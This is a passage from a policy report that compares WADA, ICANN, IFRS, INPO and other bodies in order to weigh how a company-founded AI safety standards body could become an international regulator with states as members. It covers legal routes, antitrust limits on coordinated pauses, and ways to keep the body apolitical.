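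Three months later, the foundation's trustees agreed to a Monitoring Board of public authorities, as the IASC Foundation announced in *Trustees enhance public accountability through new Monitoring Board* (2009). They had been discussing the idea since before the worst of the crisis. The SEC had given them another reason for it by making better accountability and secure funding two of its conditions for considering the standards for US companies, as the Journal of Accountancy reported at the time. The trustees created the board by amending the foundation's private constitution, so no state had to ratify a treaty, and a memorandum followed in April 2009.

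According to IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board*, the trustees wanted to copy the relationship that many countries have between a private standard-setter and the public market regulator. The board's first members were the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and two committees of the international association of securities regulators. Authorities from Brazil, South Korea and China joined later.

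The Monitoring Board approves the appointment of trustees and checks that they do their job. The trustees appoint the experts who write the standards, and only those experts vote on them. Governments have less control than the SEC has over FINRA, because they do not approve the standards. Money comes from national contributions, often raised through a levy on listed companies, from sales and licences, and from the large audit firms, which have an obvious interest in the standards but cannot vote on them.

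The trustees of the IFRS Foundation, which sets international accounting standards, gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a seat on the foundation's Monitoring Board partly in the hope that the United States would adopt the standards. The SEC has sat on the board from the start and lets foreign companies listed in the United States use the standards, but it still doesn't let American companies use them in place of US rules. Once the SEC had its seat, the trustees had little left to offer in return for adoption.

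### Sport: governments and the Olympic movement share control

In July 1998, French customs officers found a large supply of banned drugs in a car belonging to Festina, a cycling team in the Tour de France. Police raids followed, and it became hard to argue that sports bodies could control doping by themselves. The International Olympic Committee called a conference in February 1999 and proposed a new agency, but governments refused to leave it under the committee's control. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) opened that November as a foundation under Swiss private law.

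Governments and the Olympic movement hold equal numbers of seats on WADA's board and contribute equally to its budget. Recent reforms have added a few independent members to its governing bodies. Of these five cases, WADA comes closest to a regulator in which states and a private partner share control.

WADA gave governments equal seats, but this did not make its rules binding on them. Its World Anti-Doping Code, first adopted in 2003, applies to the sports federations and national anti-doping agencies that sign it. Many governments cannot legally bind themselves to a document issued by a private foundation, so governments negotiated a separate convention through UNESCO. The convention took effect in February 2007, more than seven years after WADA opened, and over 190 states have joined it.

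The convention commits states to the principles of the Code and to measures that only governments can take, such as restricting the supply of banned substances. The Code's text isn't part of the treaty, so WADA can revise it without asking states to ratify the changes. The list of banned substances is part of the treaty, but WADA's changes to it take effect unless two-thirds of the states object within 45 days, and a state that rejects a change can opt out. Frontier AI rules would need updating at least as often as a list of drugs, so this amendment procedure is probably the most useful piece of drafting in the five cases.

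Athletes and federations comply because a federation that rejects the Code can lose its place at the Olympics. WADA can also act against a country's sports bodies. In 2019 it banned Russia from major competitions for four years because Russian authorities had manipulated laboratory data, though some athletes could still compete as neutrals. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the penalty. But Russia had already run a state doping programme for years through a laboratory that WADA had accredited, and it was whistleblowers and journalists who exposed the programme.

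#### The Chinese swimmers and the American dues

In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. The Chinese authorities concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food, and WADA accepted this explanation and did not appeal. The law firm Steptoe writes that eleven of the swimmers later competed at the Tokyo Olympics and that WADA concealed the matter from its own executive board. The case became public in 2024. RNZ (2025) reports that in July of that year an investigator found that WADA had not mishandled it, but WADA had chosen the investigator, and American officials were not satisfied.

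The United States stopped paying its WADA dues in 2024 under President Biden and has not resumed under President Trump. By November 2026 it owed $11,425,221, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). A law that Trump signed in February 2026 makes further payment depend on an audit by outside anti-doping experts and independent auditors. WADA replied that dues "are not conditional" and that there would be chaos if every government attached conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*.

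WADA has a good argument, since a regulator that has to satisfy each large funder separately will not stay neutral for long. But its rules give a dissatisfied government few other options. Under WADA's statutes, The Sports Examiner explains, representatives of a country that hasn't paid lose their seats automatically on 1 January. The United States gained a seat on the executive committee only in April 2023 and lost it at the start of 2025. WADA has lost both the money and a critic, and the United States now has less chance of winning the reforms it wants from inside.

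Annual American dues equal 7 to 8% of WADA's budget. The loss could be larger because the Olympic movement matches government contributions, so WADA may lose two dollars for each dollar a government withholds. WADA has cut research funding, left posts vacant and postponed projects. In February it still described its finances as strong, with extra contributions from other governments making up much of the loss. By November its chief operating officer was warning that the consequences could be "severe", and its risk committee now ranks finances as its biggest risk (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). The board nevertheless approved a 2027 budget of $56.3 million, 8.5% more than in 2026.

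WADA has looked for a stronger penalty since 2020. One proposal would bar government officials from major sporting events if their country deliberately withheld its dues. The executive committee rejected it in 2024, with the American representative leading the opposition. In March 2026 the committee postponed a new vote until September, after the football World Cup in North America, according to WTOP News' *WADA delays decision over potential ban of Trump from major sporting events* (2026). The ban does not look like a realistic threat against a president whose own country is hosting the Olympics.

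Some of the arrears are not political. Russia says it tried to pay but sanctions and banking restrictions got in the way, and only 49% of African countries had paid their 2025 dues, according to an analysis cited by Fortune (2026).

### Internet names: governments advise and a private board decides

The US government paid for much of the early internet and used contractors to control the central directory of names such as .com and .org. In 1998 it decided to pass this work to a private body. A group around the engineer Jon Postel, who had managed internet addresses for years, set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) that September as a non-profit corporation in California. ICANN did the work under contracts with the US Department of Commerce, so it had public power from the start, but all of that power came from one government.

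ICANN enforces its rules through contracts. Companies that want to run a new domain ending, such as .shop, must sign an agreement with ICANN, as must the firms that sell names to the public. Nearly all internet users can't reach sites whose ending is missing from the central directory, so a company gains nothing by refusing to sign. These companies pay the fees that fund ICANN and pass the cost on to people who buy names. National endings, such as .de for Germany, are mostly outside this system.

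The voting members of ICANN's board are private individuals. Governments sit on an advisory committee, which sends one non-voting member to the board. Their advice carries more weight than the word "advice" suggests, and how much it should carry was the most disputed part of ICANN's 2016 reform, according to *Recommendation #11* by NCUC, a group representing non-commercial internet users. Previously, a simple majority of the board could reject government advice. *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment*, a 2014 opinion piece on CircleID, opposed a plan to require a two-thirds majority.

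Under the compromise set out in ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), the board needs a 60% majority to reject advice that the committee adopts without a formal objection from any government. If the board rejects such advice, it must also try to find a solution that both sides accept. The board must consider all other advice and explain any decision that departs from it, but such a decision needs no special majority. Any government can therefore reduce the committee's influence by objecting.

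Even under the earlier rules, governments delayed Amazon's application for the ending .amazon for years but could not stop it. Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region of South America. The United States at first opposed advice against the company, then stood aside in 2013, which allowed the committee to reach a consensus against the application. ICANN turned Amazon down. In 2017, an independent panel found that ICANN's board could not rely on the governments' advice alone and had to give adequate reasons of its own. ICANN approved the application in 2019.

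Other governments had long disliked the American contract, and some wanted a UN agency to take over. Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 made it harder to defend. In March 2014 the Department of Commerce announced that it would give up its role if several conditions were met. One was that no government-led or intergovernmental organisation could replace it, according to *Examining the Multi-stakeholder Plan for Transitioning the Internet Assigned Number Authority*, testimony from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused four US states' last-minute request to keep it in force.

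ICANN then needed someone else to hold its board to account. Its new bylaws created an "Empowered Community" of five groups, one of them the governments' committee. The community can remove directors and can enforce its powers under California law. Changes to the most important bylaws also need its approval, as Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* explains.

ICANN has since shown some independence from governments. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russian endings from the directory because, it said, imposing sanctions was not its job. But it remains subject to the law of its host state. In 2020 the non-profit body that ran .org wanted to sell the business to a private equity firm, and ICANN blocked the sale soon after California's attorney general urged it to. The American contract had ended four years earlier, but no attorney general outside the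 United States had comparable influence.

### Nuclear power: one method, with and without a strong regulator

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident at any company's plant might shut down all the others. A presidential commission told the operators to set and police their own standards of excellence. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in which no state has a vote. Every US nuclear operator joined, though no law required them to.

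INPO's inspectors visit each plant with experienced staff borrowed from other companies, then grade it. According to slides from a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, the report is confidential, but a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium or reduce its cover. If managers ignore the findings, INPO goes to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown. When some members resisted during the first five years, a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority. Chief executives also learn one another's grades at an annual conference, which seems to motivate them a good deal.

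James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave five reasons for its success in slides for CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University: the involvement of chief executives, a focus only on safety, support from the industry, accountability, and independence from members and the regulator. This is an insider's view and concentrates on how INPO works internally. It gives too little credit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants and can close them.

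In the 1980s, for example, INPO's peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was not enough until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also endorses some of INPO's programmes and prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with INPO. The United States submitted the report for international review under a treaty on nuclear safety.

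Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, disputes that INPO needs the NRC. He writes that the NRC could disappear tomorrow and plants would not be run any worse. But he also thinks that INPO is strict because companies fear enormous damages claims. If so, INPO still depends on public power, through the courts instead of a regulator.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster convinced them that a single accident could threaten nuclear power worldwide. Its members fund it and include the operators of nearly all the world's commercial nuclear plants, some of them state-owned. WANO arranges confidential peer reviews much like INPO's, but no international regulator with the NRC's powers backs it. The IAEA publishes safety standards and organises its own reviews, but it cannot close a plant, so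 WANO depends on whichever national regulator oversees each operator.

Japan's nuclear regulator was weak, and it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Brookings examines whether the agency failed through lack of resources, poor management and expertise, or capture. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff operated plants, and neither WANO nor the agency made the operator of Fukushima Daiichi protect the plant against a tsunami as large as the one that struck in March 2011.

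WANO then increased its reviews from at least once every six years to at least once every four. Its reviewers now also check whether an operator properly manages the design features that safety depends on. But they do not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Reviews by the IAEA had a similar weakness. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that American officials press the IAEA to systematically track what countries did about its reviewers' recommendations.

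The contrast between INPO and WANO suggests that a regulator's backing matters, but the two also differ in their membership. INPO deals with companies from one country that share a legal system and insurers. WANO has members from dozens of countries, including rivals, and would probably be weaker than INPO even if every national regulator were as strong as the NRC.

### Comparing the five cases

| | Weather (WMO) | Accounting (IFRS Foundation) | Sport (WADA) | Internet names (ICANN) | Nuclear power (INPO and WANO) |
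|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Heads of national weather services | Accountancy bodies from nine countries | International Olympic Committee, with governments | Internet specialists, at the US government's invitation | Nuclear operators |
| Pressure for change | A rival aviation body, and standards that members ignored | EU law, the 2008 crisis and SEC conditions | Festina scandal | Foreign objections and the 2013 surveillance disclosures | Three Mile Island for INPO, Chernobyl for WANO |
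| Legal instrument | Treaty | National and EU laws, then a private constitution and memorandum | Swiss foundation, then a UNESCO convention | US contract, then new bylaws | Private membership |
| Time taken | 22 years from the first request | 29 years to the EU law, 36 to the Monitoring Board | 16 months to the foundation, over 7 more years to the convention | 2.5 years from the announcement to the end of the contract | 9 months for INPO, 3 years for WANO |
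| Who votes | States, one vote each | Appointed experts | Governments and sport in equal numbers, with a few independents | Private directors, with governments as advisers | Operators |
| Who pays | States | National contributions, audit firms and sales | Governments and the Olympic movement | Companies that run and sell names | Operators |
| Why members comply | Shared need for data, with a right to decline | National law | Access to the Olympics, and the convention for states | Contracts and the central directory | Peer pressure, plus insurance and the NRC for INPO |
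| Problems since | Political exclusions and uneven compliance | Pressure in 2008, and no US adoption | Russian doping, the swimmers' case and unpaid dues | Disputes over advice and the host state's influence | Fukushima |

Whether states had votes in a body did not determine whether its rules were binding. States have all the votes in the WMO, but each can decline a technical rule. European companies are legally required to follow accounting standards on which governments have no vote. Adding states to the board of an AI industry body would therefore not make its rules compulsory, but a legislature could make them compulsory without any change to the body's membership.

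The bodies with real power over private parties could all affect something those parties needed. Companies needed a stock-exchange listing, sports federations a place at the Olympics, internet businesses an entry in the central directory, and American nuclear operators insurance and a licence. SAFA has no similar leverage yet, and states are best placed to provide it.

Scandals and accidents led people to set up private bodies quickly, sometimes within months. Legal commitments by states usually took years longer, but WADA began work in the meantime because sports organizations could enforce the first rules themselves. An AI body could develop in the same order if the companies accepted strict rules before any treaty existed, but so far they have not.

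None of the five cases involved companies turning their own association into a regulator with states as members. The weather directors already worked for governments, and WADA had governments on its board from the start. ICANN's founders accepted supervision by one government and later helped to end it. INPO and WANO, the two bodies that companies founded, remain private after more than thirty-five years.

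These cases are also weak evidence of how often such changes succeed, because all six organisations in the table survived and became well known. An association that asked governments for powers and got no answer would have left few records. Even the weather association looked like a failure in 1930. The cases are also too few and too different to show how much each feature contributed. For example, WADA's dispute with the United States might have arisen under any voting system.

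AI may also be harder to regulate than any of these fields, because none of these bodies had to restrain a technology that rival governments hoped to use against each other. States cooperated on weather because they all gained from it, and on accounting and sport because the stakes for national security were low. INPO and WANO deal with the safety of nuclear power stations and have no role in nuclear weapons.

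## How could an AI industry body be turned into a regulator with states as members?

To turn an industry body into a regulator, states have to give its rules legal force and its founders have to give up control. The three main legal routes differ in how much of the original body they keep.

### Three legal routes

The quickest route is for each state to pass its own law requiring frontier developers to meet the industry body's standards, much as the EU did with international accounting standards. The body stays private, and states don't need to sign an international agreement. Companies operating in a state with such a law can no longer ignore a standard or escape it by leaving the body. But they still control the drafting unless states demand a say in return for making the standards law.

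Australia could be an early test of whether states will adopt an industry body's standards. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for every frontier developer operating there, with a new regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law, thresholds or a starting date, so it could still borrow an outside standard. But on the same day it released the recommendations of its review of the OpenAI incident and called the disclosure inadequate, so it would probably change any rules it took from a body that OpenAI co-founded. If every state does the same, each will have its own version of the rules and this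 route will stall.

Alternatively, states and companies could share a foundation, as governments and the Olympic movement do in anti-doping. Companies and government ministries would sign the foundation's statutes, a private-law document that would bind the companies. States would bind themselves separately by ratifying a treaty in which they promise to make developers follow the foundation's rules. Companies would lose their majority but keep some votes. The foundation could open long before the treaty took effect, but this route would probably stall in the interval. AI developers have nothing like the Olympics to be excluded from, so they would have little reason to obey until a large market required the foundation's certificate.

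The most ambitious route is for a treaty organisation to replace the industry body, as the World Meteorological Organization replaced the weather directors' association. Only states would sign the treaty, and each would still need a national law to bind its developers. Companies would lose all their votes and could at most advise.

The industry body's board would also have to vote to close it and hand over its staff, tests and records. Employees could refuse to move. Developers would have supplied their records in confidence to a private American body, and might not want officials from other governments to read them. The secret tests would be even harder to hand over, and the United States might not let tests of cyber attack or biological weapons capabilities leave the country. Even without these problems, the treaty could stall in the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds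 majority.

A body could take these routes in turn. National laws are a sensible first step, because a willing state can pass one without waiting for the others.

### Starting soft and hardening later

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) proposed an international AI organisation and asked how formal it should be. A formal institution has a binding treaty, permanent staff and powers that states have delegated to it. A soft one issues guidelines and depends on an informal understanding. They drew on research in international law to compare the two on six trade-offs, then applied each trade-off to AI.

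| Trade-off | Formal institution | Soft institution | Their judgement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Binding | Flexible | Violations are hard to detect, which favours binding rules, but states know too little to write them yet |
| Authority | States delegate decisions | States keep their autonomy | Strong oversight will probably be indispensable, but states will resist it at first |
| Information | Members control it collectively | Each state keeps it close | States will guard it until binding rules require checks |
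| Costs | Low in the long run | Low at the start | A quick response matters more at first |
| Administration | Large central staff | Minimal staff | Minimal until there are binding rules to run |
| Type of problem | Routine | Crisis or uncertainty | AI is extremely uncertain |

Some researchers have concluded that the organisation should begin as an informal group of governments, issue non-binding standards, and become more formal once states understand the problems better. They cite as a precedent the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which became the WTO. They also accept that some bodies do well by staying informal, such as the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards.

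Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted governments in charge from the start, partly to keep open the option of a formal organisation later. An industry body would start even further from a formal institution than they recommend.

Their advice also assumes there is time to learn. Writing in May 2020, they expected enthusiasm for AI policy work to fall as the hype faded. David Robinson says model generations are now only weeks apart. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was arguing for a slowdown, and he may well be wrong about the date. But the tariff agreement of 1947 took until 1995 to become the WTO, which would be far too slow even if he were off by a decade.

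Fast progress is still a good reason to keep the tests soft, because they may need changing every few months and states cannot renegotiate a treaty that often. But by Erdélyi and Goldsmith's own criteria, soft agreements work when members gain more from cooperating than from cheating. This is roughly true of sharing test methods but not of pausing development, because a company that secretly continues gets ahead of its rivals. The duties to report incidents, admit inspectors and stop dangerous work should therefore become binding early, while the tests can stay flexible indefinitely.

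The founding charter could set a date for each step towards public control and require a vote to postpone it. A date might arrive before the tests are reliable, and some companies might refuse to sign. But without fixed dates, the companies would decide for themselves when to give up control.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Erdélyi and Goldsmith named the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) as one body that might grow into the regulator they wanted, though they noted that its structure and mandate were still unclear. Canada and France had led the project. The United States initially stayed out but joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to shape GPAI and to build a coalition that would isolate China. GPAI never became a regulator. In July 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, announced that GPAI would merge with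 its own AI work.

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the problems of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to its structure, budget and mission. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, so other members saw the two founders as being in control. To attract members, GPAI had told them that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Governments then found it almost impossible to pay money to another government's centre, and staff kept leaving. The experts who joined expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted them only to produce practical tools.

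GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years, which suggests that having many member states is poor evidence that a body works. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. A body that tested frontier models would need far more money than a policy forum.

SAFA could repeat two of these mistakes, since its three founders would control it and had not settled what its job would be.

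### A worked example, from three companies to a treaty

Suppose three US companies set up a standards body much like SAFA, but agree from the start that it will eventually become a public institution. It could pass through six stages.

| Stage | Power gained | Consent needed | Way back if a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charter | A contractual right to test members' models, see records and impose fines | The three companies | A company gives a year's notice, and the body announces its departure and keeps its past results |
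| 2. Public majority on the board | The board can pass rules that the founders oppose | The founders | A founder can resign, but the public majority stays |
| 3. States as observers | Early notice of governments' objections, and information about incidents | The board and each government, by exchange of letters | A government stops attending and remains bound to protect confidential papers |
| 4. States as voting members | Public authority over rules and budget | The founders and the board, plus each government under its own law | A state loses its vote after a notice period, and existing rules continue |
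| 5. Legal recognition of certificates | Developers without a certificate can lose access to a market | Each state's legislature, or a regulator with the necessary power | A state repeals its law, while a company that leaves must satisfy the national regulator directly |
| 6. Treaty | States must enforce the rules and pay their share | Ratification by states, and a board vote to transfer the body's assets | A state withdraws after notice, and its own law stays in force until it repeals it |

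The charter deserves the most care, because only three companies have to agree to it. It should give the body a narrow job, such as testing models and collecting incident reports, and name who will receive the tests and records if a treaty organisation takes over. The founders should also pay several years' contributions in advance. Otherwise, a company that disliked a decision could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget.

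If public directors are to hold a majority, the charter has to define who counts as public. Paul Christiano, a reported candidate for SAFA's scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's testing centre, according to 李. Someone with those ties could be a good adviser but should not count as a public director. Changes to the charter should need the support of most public directors, or the founders could later undo the arrangement.

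Observer status requires little of governments and needs no treaty. Observers could read draft rules and summaries of results without seeing the secret tests. This stage would also show which governments have staff who can follow the work.

The founders would find the next step harder, since giving states votes would permanently reduce the founders' control. Some signs suggest that they would accept public supervision. Thomas (2026), who proposed a federally supervised body in April, reports that Google adopted a similar structure in its policy framework in June. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has called for formal US standards and a regulator, ETV Bharat reports. But both companies had American supervision in mind, and may feel differently about votes for Brazil or France. The founders' main benefit would be a single certificate that many countries accepted in place of separate national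 tests.

For this reason, the body should not lose its leverage by giving away votes too early, as the accounting foundation did with the SEC. It could give each state a vote only while that state has a law in force accepting the certificates. Stages 4 and 5 would then happen together, one country at a time.

A state can recognise the body's certificates without giving up its own judgement. Australia, for example, could accept a certificate as evidence of the independent evaluation it plans to require, while its regulator kept the power to reject one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, discusses a similar domestic arrangement in which accredited evaluators test frontier models before deployment. Once states recognise the certificates, a company that leaves the body could also lose customers.

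The treaty would then commit states to keep recognising certificates and let the body update its technical rules without a new ratification each time, as the anti-doping convention does. The private foundation should keep operating until enough states have ratified, including those with the leading developers. If that never happens, the body can continue under the national laws that already recognise its certificates.

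### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once adequate safety measures are in place.

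The legal risk depends on why the other developers stop. If each decides alone, there is no agreement and little risk. If they have signed a contract to stop together, a court could well condemn it outright. They could instead make separate promises to a common auditor to stop whenever any developer's model fails a test. Felstead thinks this could still look like a joint limit on output, although independent, objective tests would help the developers argue that a court should apply the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

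In the worked example, the body would resemble the common auditor until states recognised its certificates. A 2004 US law protects standards organisations from automatic condemnation, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. It does not give the companies taking part the same protection. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, also finds that existing statutes only partly protect companies that agree to slow down.

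Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Publicly, Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", while Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Treating talking about safety and agreeing to slow down as separate requests resolves some of this disagreement.

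An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure and lost. Another thought a standards organisation might be able to deal with safety within existing law.

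The body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. A 2014 policy statement already supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, which would help with incident reports, but according to the article, it probably does not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Even a favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or other countries' competition authorities.

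Leaving coordinated pauses out of the charter would therefore be safer. The body could report a failed test and let each company decide alone what to do, until national laws gave someone the power to order a pause. An international body's order would also need force in US law before a company could safely rely on it in the US. For its first few years, the body probably could not coordinate the slowdown that Demis Hassabis hoped it would.

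### Chinese developers and other outsiders

A body with three American founders would start without any Chinese developer. Erdélyi and Goldsmith write that groups that are powerful at home but had no part in the international negotiations, or lost the argument there, often refuse to accept the rules as legitimate and obstruct them when their country tries to apply them. China's government and developers could easily react this way to rules that Americans had already written.

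Excluding China would also create a legal difficulty. Under the WTO's agreement on services, international standards count only if they come from organisations open to all WTO members, including China. A country that barred uncertified Chinese models would find the ban harder to defend if Chinese institutions could not join the certifying body.

The charter could admit any developer whose models reached a published threshold, wherever it was based, and the board could offer China an observer seat before settling the first rules. Testing would remain difficult, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to send an unreleased model to a laboratory in California, and the founders would not want their secret tests run in Beijing. A jointly supervised laboratory in a third country might work, but the US and Chinese governments would both have to allow the models and tests to leave.

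Smaller American and allied developers worry instead that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. 李 reports that SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. A slight change in the threshold could impose an expensive test on a competitor or spare a founder's own product. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objects to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Gomez has a stake in this because he competes with the founders, but one of the Chamber's experts also noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

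Starting with soft law could make this problem worse. Erdélyi and Goldsmith observe that soft law can let powerful parties protect their interests while giving up little. If states later made the body's standards compulsory, they could give legal force to choices the founders made when nobody else had a vote. As a safeguard, every rule from that period could expire two years after states gained their votes, unless the enlarged membership readopted it. States would then have to examine each of the founders' rules before keeping it, though companies would have less certainty and a good test might lapse because states could not agree on it.

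## Which rules would make the body apolitical?

People who want an "apolitical" regulator may have any of four things in mind:

- It serves no single state, bloc or company.
- It decides by technical criteria that it has published beforehand.
- Governments can't interfere with its daily work.
- It makes no value judgements.

Rules can help the regulator use technical criteria, resist pressure and avoid serving any single state, but no rule can keep value judgements out of its decisions. Achieving one of those three aims doesn't guarantee the others. For example, staff could apply published criteria without interference and still serve one government if that government wrote the criteria.

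### Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable

A test can estimate how often a model helps a user plan a cyber attack, but it can't determine what rate is acceptable. Regulators in other fields have had to set such limits themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Aircraft designers have to show that any failure that would cause a crash is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate whether a plant or an aircraft meets these limits, but the limits depend on how people weigh safety against cost and convenience.

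An AI regulator that copied one of these numbers would still be making the choice. If a widely used AI system exposed eight billion people to risk at the British limit, about 800,000 of them would die each year.

Anthropic and the US government have already disagreed about how much risk is too much. The government apparently issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method was narrow, had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and enabled nothing that other public models couldn't do. It argued that recalling models for such a reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But even if both sides had accepted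 the same test results, they would still have had to decide whether a narrow weakness justified withdrawing a widely used product.

The choice of which harms to regulate is a value judgement too. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would limit an international body to catastrophes, leaving out privacy, bias and market regulation because states disagree too much about them. This is a sensible way to reach an agreement, but it still ranks some people's concerns above others', and a government whose citizens suffer mainly from biased systems might rank them differently.

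Member states should set the acceptable level of risk by voting publicly, and leave the regulator's staff to apply it. Citizens could then see which governments had accepted which risks, and the staff would not have to present a political choice as a scientific finding.

### A narrow mandate

INTERPOL, which connects police forces in 196 countries, has one of the strictest bans on politics of any international body. Its *Legal documents* lists neutrality among INTERPOL's four main principles and quotes Article 3 of the constitution, which forbids any activity "of a political, military, religious or racial character". The ban lets governments that are hostile to each other cooperate against ordinary crime without endorsing one another's politics.

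INTERPOL's best-known tool is the red notice, which asks police everywhere to find a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. Staff check each notice before circulating it, and a separate commission hears complaints afterwards.

Some governments abuse red notices anyway. In January 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC reported on thousands of leaked INTERPOL documents. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* found that in 2024 INTERPOL's staff identified 2,462 notices and similar requests that broke its rules, and at least 322 people had their files removed after complaining. The commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia that year, and close to half failed its review. That share can't be applied to all Russian notices, because people are more likely to complain about a bad notice, and because complaints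 miss some abuse of people who can't afford a lawyer. Russia had 4,817 active red notices in September 2024, more than any other country, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026).

Article 3 is hard to apply because a government can describe a political case as an ordinary crime. Russia accused the businessman Igor Pestrikov of helping to misappropriate funds, as Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* recounts. It sent its request as a "diffusion", which goes only to selected countries, and Pestrikov waited seven months for the commission to answer his complaint. Belarus, already under closer scrutiny, turned to a database that INTERPOL monitors less closely than red notices. Belarus had an opposition figure's car listed as stolen, and police arrested her near the Albanian-Greek border.

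INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024) explains at length how its staff apply the ban. But a careful definition of "political" is of limited use when staff get most of their information about a case from the government that wants the arrest. INTERPOL has also been lenient with some of the worst offenders. It put Russia under extra checks after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Disclose reports that it has since lifted them.

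The ban has still done some good, because it gives the commission a reason to cancel requests. According to Amnesty International USA, the commission has overturned more cases from Russia than from any other country.

An AI regulator with a narrow mandate could face similar abuse. A government that wanted to delay a foreign competitor could report the competitor's model as a safety risk, and the complaint would look purely technical. The regulator should therefore test such claims itself before acting. It should also publish how many complaints each state makes and how many turn out to be unfounded. INTERPOL refuses to publish its notices by country, which is partly why the pattern of abuse came to light only through a leak.

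A narrow mandate also gives some states less reason to join. Governments without frontier developers may care more about access to AI or its effects on jobs, which the body would not cover, than about the testing of models built elsewhere.

### Staff who take no instructions

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter is the usual model for an independent staff. It forbids the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits every member state not to try to influence them.

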